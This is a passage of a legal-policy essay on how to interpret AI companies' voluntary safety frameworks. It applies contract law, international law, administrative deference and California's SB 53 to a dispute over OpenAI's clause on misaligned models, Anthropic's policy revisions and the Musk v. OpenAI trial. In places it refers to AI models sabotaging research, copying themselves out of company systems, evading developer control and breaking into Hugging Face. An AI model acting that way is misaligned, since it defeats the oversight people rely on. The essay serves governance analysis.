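The objection about voting is weaker for a company than for a legislature. OpenAI issued its framework and its launch post on the same day and under the same name, so it can hardly disown the post. But the objection about selective citation is stronger. Only OpenAI can search its drafts and messages, and it can publish just the helpful ones, whereas anyone can search the Congressional Record for a speech that hurts the other side's case. A company also explains itself with no opponent present, while a senator who misdescribes a bill may be contradicted by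 the next speaker.

### Ranking the evidence

The evidence about a safety framework can be ranked by its date, by the speaker's interest in the answer and by whether the public could see it. From strongest to weakest, the order is roughly this:

| Evidence | Date | Speaker's interest | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redlines (copies that mark every changed word) | Same day as the new text | Hardly matters, since the copy contains no argument | Yes |
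| Drafts and internal messages | Before publication | Usually low, as the writers are talking to colleagues | No |
| Launch posts and change logs | Same day | Moderate: the company wants to look careful and consistent | Yes |
| Statements by staff or outside readers before any dispute | Soon after publication | Low, while nothing depends on the answer | Often |
| The company's own practice | Later, case by case | Varies: costly practice is better evidence than convenient practice | Partly |
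| Testimony by staff who have left | Often years later | May favour either side | Sometimes |
| Statements of intent once a dispute is in view | Late | High | Yes |

A statement's date matters most because people can tailor what they say to a dispute only if they foresee it, which they may do well before a critic complains. Once a company can release a model only if a clause has a particular meaning, what it says about that clause belongs in the bottom row.

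A late statement can deserve more weight than usual when it goes against the speaker's interest. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy. It thought the new tests were better, but it acknowledged that on one reading of the policy, it should also have amended the policy. It listed the episode among its shortfalls and said it would "proactively clarify policy ambiguities" in future. Anthropic had little to gain by drawing attention to the stricter reading, so a reader can give that statement more weight than one that excuses the company. For the same reason, Karnofsky's concession in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers had good reason to expect a binding promise deserves more weight than his account of the original goals.

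Whether the public could see the evidence is the most debatable of the three tests. A safety framework is addressed to the public, who could rely only on what they could see, and someone chooses which private evidence reaches outsiders. An intentionalist might still drop the test, because people are often franker in private. A full set of drafts would largely remove the selection problem, which is why drafts rank so high in the table despite being private. A single helpful email that the company chose to publish would rank much lower.

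Redlines rank first because they require readers to take so little on trust. In May 2025, Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to its security standard. In the same note, it said that the policy had previously excluded only insiders compromised by a state, and that the new version also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. It is a fact that the footnote changed, but whether the change was minor is a matter of opinion, and Habryka's later complaint depended on that question. By late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but listed none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to use, but without one readers depended more heavily on the company's description of what had changed.

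Contract lawyers may be surprised that practice ranks low, because they give great weight to how the parties behaved before a dispute. The other party to a contract is watching and can object, so its silence suggests agreement. A safety framework has no such party. A company may also do more than a clause requires out of caution, or less by mistake, and its conduct alone won't show which. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 had this weakness as evidence, because the company never tied them to the clause on halting development.

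Former staff may know more than any change log records. But they may also hold shares in the company, resent it or have signed an agreement not to criticise it, and they are working from memory. Their testimony is much stronger if they can point to something written at the time.

### Whose "intended meaning"?

By this ranking, OpenAI's February 2026 note about its clause on misaligned models is weak evidence. The note came late, and although it appeared before the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI already had an interest in how the clause was read, because the stricter reading might have required more than its monitoring could provide. The note could still be true, since interested parties often tell the truth and may be the only ones who know it.

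OpenAI also does not say whose intention the note describes. The words "our intended meaning" could refer to the person who wrote that row of the table, the leaders who approved the framework or the staff who had to apply it in February.

The better-ranked evidence is limited. In its April 2025 launch post, OpenAI did not mention safeguards for internal deployment and described High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". This slightly favours the critics because it links the commitments to the thresholds alone. But a short summary leaves out many conditions, and this may have been one of them.

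There was no earlier practice to consult, and OpenAI's preparations don't clearly support either reading. If the drafters had meant long-range autonomy to determine whether the safeguards were required, OpenAI would probably have started developing a good test for it, but in February the company was still relying on substitutes. If they had meant High cyber capability to be enough, suitable safeguards would probably have been ready for the first model that reached it. But OpenAI wrote that its work on cyber risk had so far "focused primarily on misuse", and that its internal monitoring had grown out of an effort to detect deception before the launch of GPT-5. The drafters may well not have thought hard about the item, in which case there may be no original intention to recover.

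The edit history of that table row up to 15 April 2025, with the drafters' comments, could probably settle the matter. It would confirm OpenAI's account if an early draft required the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, and an editor moved those words to the column on risks to avoid repetition. A comment that High cyber capability was enough, or evidence that the drafters had deliberately removed the condition, would refute that account. If the history contained no discussion of the point, the note would describe what staff in 2026 thought the clause should mean.

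The memo that recommended the framework to OpenAI's leaders would be the next best evidence, if it discussed this item. An internal plan from later in 2025 for the first High cyber launch would also help, though it would show how successors read the clause rather than what the drafters meant. OpenAI often has good reason to keep safety documents private, but the history of one row in a published table would do little to help an attacker.

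### Promises that never reached the text

Some assurances are never written into a policy, and the parol evidence rule makes them hard to enforce. In *Mitchill v. Lath* (1928), decided by New York's highest court, the sellers of a farm had orally promised to remove an ugly ice house across the road. The written contract did not mention the promise, and the court refused to enforce it because people who meant to be bound by such a term would naturally have included it in the contract.

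When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests, some critics objected that the company's leaders had earlier given the impression that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The public evidence for such a promise consists mainly of recollections of private conversations, some of them second-hand, published after the release. No recording or note from the time seems to have been made public. This evidence is too weak to establish what anyone promised or that anyone broke a promise.

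There is better evidence of what Anthropic did. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls that the company had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. He says that Anthropic held it back for fear of starting an arms race, and calls the decision "very commercially expensive". This recollection is late and flattering, but Anthropic had published a similar account in March 2023, a year before the argument over Claude 3. It said that it had put safety research with Claude ahead of public release, and had begun to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Together, the two accounts make it likely that Anthropic held back in 2022, but they do not show that it promised to keep doing so.

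The ice house case suggests looking for a firmer commitment in the document where it would naturally appear. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 set conditions on training and deploying models, so a promise to stay behind the frontier would have belonged there. Those conditions depended on safeguards, not on what competitors had released. A textualist would take the absence of such a promise as a sign that Anthropic had not made one to the public.

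That reasoning is less convincing for people who heard an assurance in private. The parol evidence rule applies when both sides accepted the written version as final, and these listeners had accepted nothing. Courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it, for instance by investing money, and lost by doing so. But that person must first prove a clear promise, and a general impression of a company's strategy would hardly be enough.

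### Founders' emails in court

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put much of this kind of evidence before a judge. Musk, a co-founder, donated about $38 million in the company's early years and sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case concerned OpenAI's structure, not its safety framework, but both sides had to argue about what people had promised in emails and founding documents.

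In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent *Musk v. Altman* to trial in an order that set out the founders' exchanges about OpenAI's nonprofit structure. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI without "a firm commitment" to remain a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent word that he would like to continue with it. In November, Brockman wrote in his private files that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

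Brockman's notes would rank high in the table because he wrote them at the time, for himself and against his own interest. But contract law generally holds people to what they led others to believe, whatever they privately thought, so the notes could not change what Altman and Brockman had told Musk. They mattered more to whether those assurances were honest. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), the judge pointed to Brockman's communications when she refused to throw out the fraud claims.

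The judge was more cautious about whether the emails had created an enforceable obligation. In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, and called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up". There was also evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

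By January 2026 the judge thought the evidence unclear but sufficient for a trial. Musk said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit, and she noted that both terms were consistent with OpenAI's "charter and mission". She used the charter to support the outside evidence rather than to exclude it. This approach suited the claim, because a charitable trust depends on what the donor showed an intention to create. She did not find that Musk was right, since at that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting dismissal.

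In October 2025, after the judge ordered him to choose, Musk pursued a claim of unjust enrichment instead of his claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract. The contract claim was the closest parallel to a disputed commitment. Musk later dropped the fraud claims too, and Fortune (2026) counted two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remaining for trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

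The jury decided neither on its merits. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, it deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or not known to him, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

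OpenAI's lead lawyer called the decision "a substantive one". It was substantive for Musk, who lost, but it established nothing about what the founders' emails or the charter had promised, so neither side in a dispute over a safety framework can cite it on that point. Musk saw Brockman's files because the judge allowed him to bring his claim as a donor, and the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over evidence. A critic who has only read OpenAI's framework has no comparable claim, and so no obvious way to obtain the drafts of even a single table row.

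## Who gets the benefit of the doubt: the drafter or the public

Without the drafts, a reader may consider the text, the purpose and the outside evidence and still find two reasonable meanings. Lawyers then turn to a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt, but these rules conflict. Contract law usually favors the reading that goes against whoever wrote the words. International law gives the benefit of the doubt to a state that made a promise freely. American administrative law sometimes accepts an agency's reading of its own rule.

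### Against the drafter

The contract rule is called contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one putting it forward". Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a scholarly summary that American courts often follow, an interpreter choosing among reasonable meanings should generally prefer the one that "operates against the party who supplies the words". The section covers a "promise" as well as an agreement, so it isn't limited to documents signed by two sides, although the Restatement as a whole deals with promises that courts will enforce.

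California has made the rule a statute. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 1654* (2024), if the other rules leave an uncertainty, a court should read the contract most strongly against "the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". That is usually the drafter, but it could be a customer who insisted on adding an obscure phrase to a seller's form. An older version of the section, quoted in *Lassing v. James* (1895), included a presumption that the person making the promise had caused the uncertainty, but the current version does not. For a safety framework the difference hardly matters, because the company both wrote the text and made the promise.

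Courts apply the rule most heavily to standard forms, especially insurance policies, which customers seldom get to negotiate. *Construction Against The Draftsman*, a legal reference text, says the rule serves little purpose between sophisticated businesses with similar bargaining power that negotiated the wording. California is less restrictive. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation* (2023), a model jury instruction, cites a 2008 decision that applied the rule to a negotiated agreement and an earlier one that applied it "with particular force" to take-it-or-leave-it contracts. But jurors may use this instruction only if they still cannot agree after trying every other instruction on interpretation.

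The rule has two main justifications. The drafter could have prevented the problem by writing more clearly, and the other side often had no say in the wording. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg combined them in a 2015 dissent that the American Law Institute has quoted. She argued that a party should not be able to write an ambiguous term, bind someone else to it and then benefit from the ambiguity in a dispute.

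Neither justification concerns what the drafter meant, a point illustrated by the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lamps Plus, Inc., et al. v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked an employee of a lighting company into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 colleagues. One of them, Frank Varela, sued on behalf of the group, but he had signed an agreement to arbitrate disputes privately. The agreement was ambiguous about group claims, so a lower court read it against the company and allowed them. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It reasoned that contra proferentem applies only when a court cannot determine what the parties intended, so the rule cannot supply the consent that federal law requires for group arbitration.

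OpenAI could argue that this reasoning also covers its safety framework, since a voluntary commitment rests on consent too. That argument is doubtful because the decision depended on a statute about arbitration, and courts still apply contra proferentem to ordinary contracts, which also rest on consent. But under the decision, a critic who relies on the rule can argue only that an unclear clause should be read against OpenAI, not that OpenAI must have meant the stricter reading.

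### A charter that investors did not write

The closest analogy to a safety framework is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Kaiser Alum. Corp. v. Matheson* (1996). In 1994, Kaiser Aluminum issued preferred shares that would later convert into common shares, and set out the holders' rights in a document that became part of its corporate charter. Two years later, the company planned to exchange each common share for a third of a share with full voting rights and two thirds of a share with a tenth of a vote. It wanted the preferred holders to receive the same mixture when their shares converted.

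The parties disagreed about what "Common Stock" meant in the clause that adjusted the conversion. The drafter had capitalized the term in most places but had written "common stock" for shares issued in a reclassification. The holders argued that the capitalized term always meant the old shares. Kaiser replied that the drafter had only been distinguishing old shares from new, and that the capitalized term would refer to the new shares once they had replaced the old. The court called the document "hopelessly unclear" on the point. It found neither reading fully satisfying, but it ruled for the holders and upheld a preliminary order blocking the plan.

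Before doing so, the court decided not to look at outside evidence. The negotiating history would show, at most, what Kaiser and the bank that sold the shares had been thinking, and investors had taken no part in those talks. The court also worried that similar wording appears in many companies' documents, and that identical words would acquire different meanings if each document were read in light of its own drafting history. The first reason applies well to OpenAI's framework. The edit history of a table row would show only what people inside the company thought, so a Delaware judge might disregard the evidence an intentionalist would most like to see. The second reason is weaker because safety frameworks have no standard wording, although OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that it had drawn on Meta's criteria and that its reports paralleled Anthropic's.

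The court resolved the doubt against Kaiser because a company that issues shares is much better placed than its investors to clarify the terms "in advance of disputes". Kaiser had also shown that it could write clear terms, since elsewhere in the same document it stated that after a merger the preferred holders would get whatever the common holders got. A critic could make a similar argument about OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI attached explicit conditions to other safeguards in the same table.

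The analogy fails on one important point, because the court was protecting the reasonable expectations of investors who had paid for their Kaiser shares, while the public paid nothing for OpenAI's framework. The Delaware Supreme Court also acknowledged that courts disagree about applying the rule to complex financial documents, and it warned against using the rule to avoid the hard work of interpretation.

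### In favour of the one who promised

International law has rules for unilateral promises. In 1974 France's president and ministers announced that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand had already sued over the tests, and the International Court of Justice held that the announcements were legally binding, even though France had received nothing in return. The court added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively.

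The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, built on that judgment in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States*. Under Principle 7, a declaration creates an obligation only if it is "stated in clear and specific terms". If the scope of the obligation is in doubt, interpreters must read it "in a restrictive manner". They must give weight first to the text, together with its context and the circumstances in which it was made.

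There are several reasons to read a free promise narrowly. Someone who paid for a promise may lose part of what they bought if a court reads it narrowly, but someone who received it free has less to lose. Parties to a contract also test each other's wording, so the final version reflects limits that both accepted. Nobody tests the wording of a unilateral promise in this way, and its maker has clearly accepted only what a narrow reading requires. Finally, a government that expected the most generous reading of every statement would make fewer of them. The International Court of Justice was more cautious still in 1986, when it declined to find a binding promise in a remark that Mali's president had made to a news agency. It said that judges need particular care when a declaration has no specific addressee, as is the case with a safety framework addressed to the general public.

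However, these principles would also limit OpenAI's freedom to withdraw a promise. The International Law Commission based the binding force of a declaration on good faith and entitled other states to rely on it. A state may not revoke its promise arbitrarily, and whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the promise and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A company that adopted only the narrow reading of a promise's scope would be leaving out these limits on withdrawal. OpenAI could answer that the principles also take account of any terms about revocation in the declaration itself, and that it said from the start that it would revise its framework.

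It is also debatable whether a safety framework is a gift. OpenAI received no payment, but it could expect to gain the trust of customers, recruits and officials. Gallagher describes how lawmakers in California, New York and Europe built their first rules around frameworks companies had already written. A company that helps shape its own regulation this way has received something valuable, although the public never agreed to the exchange.

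### Letting the author decide

A third rule lets the body that wrote the words decide what they mean. American courts have long accepted an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation unless it is plainly wrong, a practice usually traced to a 1945 Supreme Court decision. The justification is that Congress gave the agency the power to make the rule, and presumably wanted it to settle the technical and policy questions the rule left open.

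In 1996 the legal scholar John Manning argued that when courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, they give the agency a reason to write vaguely. If Congress writes a vague statute, someone else will decide what it means, so Congress has a reason to be precise. An agency that writes a vague regulation can choose the meaning later and expect the courts to accept it. It also avoids formally amending the regulation, which would normally require it to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote a leading decision in favour of deference in 1997 but later came to agree with Manning.

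The Supreme Court reconsidered the practice in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs refused him. The department later agreed to pay, but only from the date of his 2006 request to reopen the case. Earlier payments depended on whether certain service records were "relevant" under the department's regulation. An appeals court found the word ambiguous and accepted the department's reading.

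The Supreme Court kept deference but attached conditions to it, and sent the case back because the appeals court had declared the regulation ambiguous too quickly. The appeals court then decided that the word had only one reasonable meaning in context and ruled against Kisor again. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a separate practice of deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, but it did not overrule *Kisor*.

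Justice Elena Kagan also answered Manning's argument. She wrote that nobody had produced real evidence that agencies draft vaguely to gain power, and that agencies have strong reasons not to. They want people to comply, which is easier with clear rules, and they know that a later administration could use a vague rule for purposes they oppose.

Manning's argument is in some ways stronger for a company. An agency mostly interprets rules that bind other people, whereas OpenAI interprets a rule that binds only itself, so it gains directly from a lenient reading. A company can change its framework whenever it likes, so it has less need than an agency to use vague text to avoid a slow amendment procedure. But an amendment that weakens a promise is easy to notice and awkward to explain, while a new interpretation leaves the text looking as strong as before. There is no evidence that OpenAI left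 its clause on misaligned models unclear on purpose, but the incentive exists even without a plan, because under deference nobody at the company loses anything by leaving an unclear sentence alone.

Kagan's point about later administrations also applies to companies. Safety staff who leave a clause vague to preserve their own discretion give the same discretion to successors who may care less about safety.

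### The misalignment clause under each rule

OpenAI's reading of its clause, on which High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards only in combination with long-range autonomy, does not do well under the *Kisor* conditions:

| Condition for deference | OpenAI's February 2026 reading |
|---|---|
| The rule is still ambiguous after a judge has used all the ordinary tools, and the agency's reading is reasonable | Met, but narrowly: the critics have the better textual argument |
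| The reading is an official position | Probably met: OpenAI published it in a system card, but did not say who had approved it |
| The reading draws on the agency's expertise | Partly met: one part of the question is technical and the other is not |
| The reading is a fair and considered judgment | Doubtful: it first appeared in the safety report for the launch that depended on it |
| The reading does not cause unfair surprise | Mixed: many readers expected the stricter rule, but at least one specialist had seen the other possibility |

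OpenAI had the expertise to judge what a model would need in order to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. It explained in the card that strong cyber skills remove one obstacle to such attempts, but that success would also take other abilities, such as long-range autonomy. That is a technical reason for preferring its reading. But OpenAI has no special authority on whether a condition in one column of a table governs a requirement in the next column, because that is a question of ordinary reading.

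Courts also refuse to defer to a position that an agency adopts to help it in a lawsuit or to defend its past actions. OpenAI's note came before the Midas Project's complaint, so it doesn't fit that description exactly. But OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and it had never applied its reading to an earlier model. A judge would probably refuse to defer on this ground.

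The surprise condition protects people who might be punished for something they reasonably thought was allowed. OpenAI is in the position of both the agency and the party that must obey, so a lenient reading could surprise only the public.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody gave OpenAI the authority that Congress gives an agency. OpenAI did authorize its Safety Advisory Group, in section 3.2 of the framework, to make the final determination "in cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered". Everybody agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex was covered, and the dispute was about which safeguards it needed. A textualist would infer from the wording of section 3.2 that OpenAI had not given the group the last word on other ambiguities.

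OpenAI might point instead to an appendix, under which the Safety Advisory Group oversees "adherence" to the framework and the company's leadership makes "all final decisions". But the power to approve a launch is different from the power to decide what an earlier promise meant. If leadership had both, it could never break the framework, because any launch it approved would comply by definition. In its statement to Nolan, OpenAI credited the group only with confirming that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which is a question of fact.

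If deference fails, OpenAI's reading can still persuade people on its merits, and the question returns to the text.

Contra proferentem leads to the critics' reading more directly. If the two readings are evenly balanced, the doubt counts against OpenAI, and every High cyber model in large-scale internal use needs the safeguards. But the rule is a last resort, and some critics would say they don't need it. Gallagher writes that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the clause was not ambiguous.

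A restrictive reading supports OpenAI's interpretation. Both sides agree that the safeguards are necessary when a High cyber model in large-scale internal use also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI clearly promised them only in that case, so a restrictive reader would enforce the promise only there.

Restrictive reading may also apply sooner than contra proferentem. The Supreme Court of Delaware required a "hopeless ambiguity", whereas Principle 7 requires only "doubt". A reader who finds the critics' interpretation somewhat more likely, but is not certain, might therefore rule for the critics under Delaware's approach without using a tie-breaker, but for OpenAI under Principle 7. Principle 7 also puts the text first, so a reader could resolve the doubt before reaching the restrictive rule. The result depends on how much doubt is enough, which neither the Delaware court nor the Commission specified.

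If, as Nolan suggested, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July met OpenAI's own condition, then the clause was satisfied on both readings and none of the three tie-breaking rules was needed.

### Clarifying the rule before the release

The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The argument has the same basis as the Delaware decision, since only OpenAI could change the words. It also does not depend on what the drafters meant.

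OpenAI had time to amend the clause. It had warned in 2025 that its upcoming models were likely to reach High for cybersecurity, and according to the system card, the safeguards against misuse took months of work. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of those safeguards, in campaigns that began with a model from December and ended with one from January. OpenAI needed no outside approval to make an amendment, and Stein-Perlman had publicly expressed doubt about the clause the previous April.

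OpenAI can reply that it clarified the rule in the card on launch day, and Nolan reports that the company described the note as a clarification. The company itself drew attention to the problem, when a less open one might have said nothing. But a clarification published with the release gives nobody a chance to object beforehand. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships, so a period for public objection is the only check available.

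An earlier clarification might not have made the model any safer. OpenAI could have added its autonomy condition in January and released the same model with the same safeguards in February. Critics would have complained that the company had weakened its framework, as they did when Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. But everyone would have known which promise was in force when the model came out. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the episode especially embarrassing because California's new law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", which the company may change as long as it is honest about it.

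A company can clarify only the ambiguities that somebody has noticed, and some will appear only when someone has to classify an unexpected model. The demand for clarity is therefore fairest when outsiders have already pointed out the problem, as they had here.

### Would companies promise less?

If every doubt about a commitment's meaning counts against the company that made it, lawyers will advise the company to promise less. This objection is serious because no company has to offer a generous framework, and the first frameworks were entirely voluntary. A developer that publishes a detailed commitment gives critics more sentences to dispute than one that publishes a page of general principles.

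This effect has occurred in insurance. From the early 1970s, standard American business policies excluded pollution damage unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Some courts found "sudden" ambiguous, read it against the insurers to mean "unexpected", and made them pay for leaks that had gone on for years. In the mid-1980s the insurers replaced the clause with one that excluded nearly all pollution, which left customers with a clearer policy but less cover.

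Gallagher describes something similar at Anthropic. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. By Gallagher's account, the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This is evidence that a company writes more cautiously when its words have legal consequences. It is weaker evidence about contra proferentem, because Anthropic was responding to the prospect of enforcement, which existed under any method of interpretation.

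The best reply is that a company can avoid the rule by writing clearly, which is usually easier than withdrawing the promise. OpenAI could have avoided the February dispute by adding "for models with long-range autonomy" to one line of a table. The public would have had a narrower promise but lost little in practice, since OpenAI was not treating the broader one as binding. Readers would also have known in April 2025 that a High cyber model without that autonomy might run inside the company without these safeguards, and could have objected then.

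The other two rules, restrictive reading and automatic deference, create a worse incentive. Under either, a company can publish a sentence that most people take as a strong commitment, get credit for it, and later be held only to a weaker one. More promises of that kind would be of little use to people who have to rely on them.

This reply works well for ambiguity but poorly for vagueness. Section 206 helps a reader choose among reasonable meanings, and OpenAI's misalignment clause has two. The promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm has one meaning but an unlimited number of possible standards. The strictest standard would forbid almost any release, which OpenAI cannot have been offering and no sensible reader would have expected. The drafters could not have fixed this with a few more words, because in 2025 nobody knew how to measure the remaining risk well enough to put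 a number on it. The case for reading a free promise narrowly is therefore much stronger for this wording than for a missing condition that OpenAI could have added at any time.

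## How laws change the reading of a voluntary framework

The case for a narrow reading of a voluntary promise weakens when a law requires the company to make and keep it. California has had such a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), since January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The companies still choose most of what goes into the framework, but if the state sues, a court decides what the words mean.

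### What California requires

The main duties are in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The subjects include its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The section doesn't specify where a threshold must be set or how well a safeguard must work.

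The law is about catastrophic risk, which, according to a California Assembly bill analysis, means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

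With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework and their results. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

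A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework. The Attorney General enforces these duties, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so a company may worry more about being found in breach than about the fine.

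### "Comply with"

The words "comply with" favour a textualist reading of the framework. A company has to conspicuously publish the document it must comply with, and the public can't see a private understanding among the drafters.

The rule on modifications supports this reading. If a company could comply by following whatever it now says it meant, it would never have to publish or justify a modification. A company can fairly object that a sincere clarification isn't a modification, but under SB 53 a judge can decide which it is.

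The same rule is more generous to companies than their critics might like, because the 30 days run from the change. A developer could apparently alter its framework, release a model and publish the new text some weeks later. It is unclear which version the developer would have to follow in the meantime, but it is probably the published one, since a single framework is the object of all four verbs. Even so, the Midas Project demanded more than the deadline requires when it called on OpenAI in February to clarify its clause before the release.

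Unusually, a purposive reading of *California SB 53* (2025) supports a textual reading of the frameworks written under it. The California Legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", while adding that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as one under which companies are trusted to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. Officials can't check a company against its framework if the company decides what the framework means only after a dispute begins.

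Reading a loose framework closely does not make it strict. The statute requires a developer to describe its approach, and OpenAI wrote much of its legal framework as description, saying that it "may solicit" outside advice and "implements appropriate safety mitigations". The duty to comply probably obliges a developer to keep up the practices it describes, but "may" still leaves outside advice optional, and "appropriate" is as vague as before. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces as it implements the law.

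A company threatened with a penalty might argue, as Rudy Stanko successfully did about Montana's speed limit, that nobody should be punished for breaking a rule too vague to follow. The argument may be weaker for the company because, unlike Stanko, it wrote the rule it is accused of breaking.

### An honest mistake

Suppose a company adopts a reasonable reading of an unclear clause, acts on it and announces that it has complied, and a court later prefers another reading. SB 53 has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so the company would probably not be liable for the announcement.

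A company that read its framework reasonably and in good faith could still be liable for what it did. The good-faith exception begins "This subdivision does not apply", and that subdivision covers only statements. The duty to comply is in a different subdivision, which has no such exception. Because legislators wrote a good-faith exception for one subdivision, lawyers would normally infer that they left it out of the other on purpose. That inference counts against the argument that legislators can't have wanted to punish a reasonable reading.

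In February, OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. If a court later adopted the critics' reading of the clause on misaligned models, OpenAI would probably not be liable for that statement, because a specialist had noticed the other reading the year before. A missing safeguard would be a separate question, though OpenAI's honesty could still help it there, because the Attorney General decides whether to sue and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

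The two questions also call for different evidence. Compliance depends mainly on what the company's text means, but good faith depends on what its staff believed, so drafts and internal messages become relevant even to a textualist judge. State investigators can demand documents that no outside critic could get. Around the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced such a demand in its investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says the subpoena seeks details about the models' security and risks. Neither account mentions the drafting of a framework.

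### The missing tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026 and stated in it that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of the Californian law. The framework names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election; and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI grades models in tiers from one to three.

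In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to these models and that framework has no assessment of this risk.

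OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, and said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

Forlini describes the governance framework as a promise to assign each new model a tier in all four categories. The document itself promises less:

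| Category | Tiers in the governance framework | Nearest match in the Preparedness Framework | Part of California's "catastrophic risk"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High and Critical, in almost the same words | Yes, when the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, with Tiers 2 and 3 about biology and chemistry | High and Critical for biology and chemistry | Yes, when the model gives expert-level help |
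| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Self-improvement, which covers only part of it | Yes, when the model evades control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Not by itself |

OpenAI's document contains no risk tier for manipulation, although OpenAI wrote under that heading that "this risk tier" needed more research. For the other categories, OpenAI said it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews them before it accepts the remaining risk. It did not expressly promise to publish the tier a model had reached.

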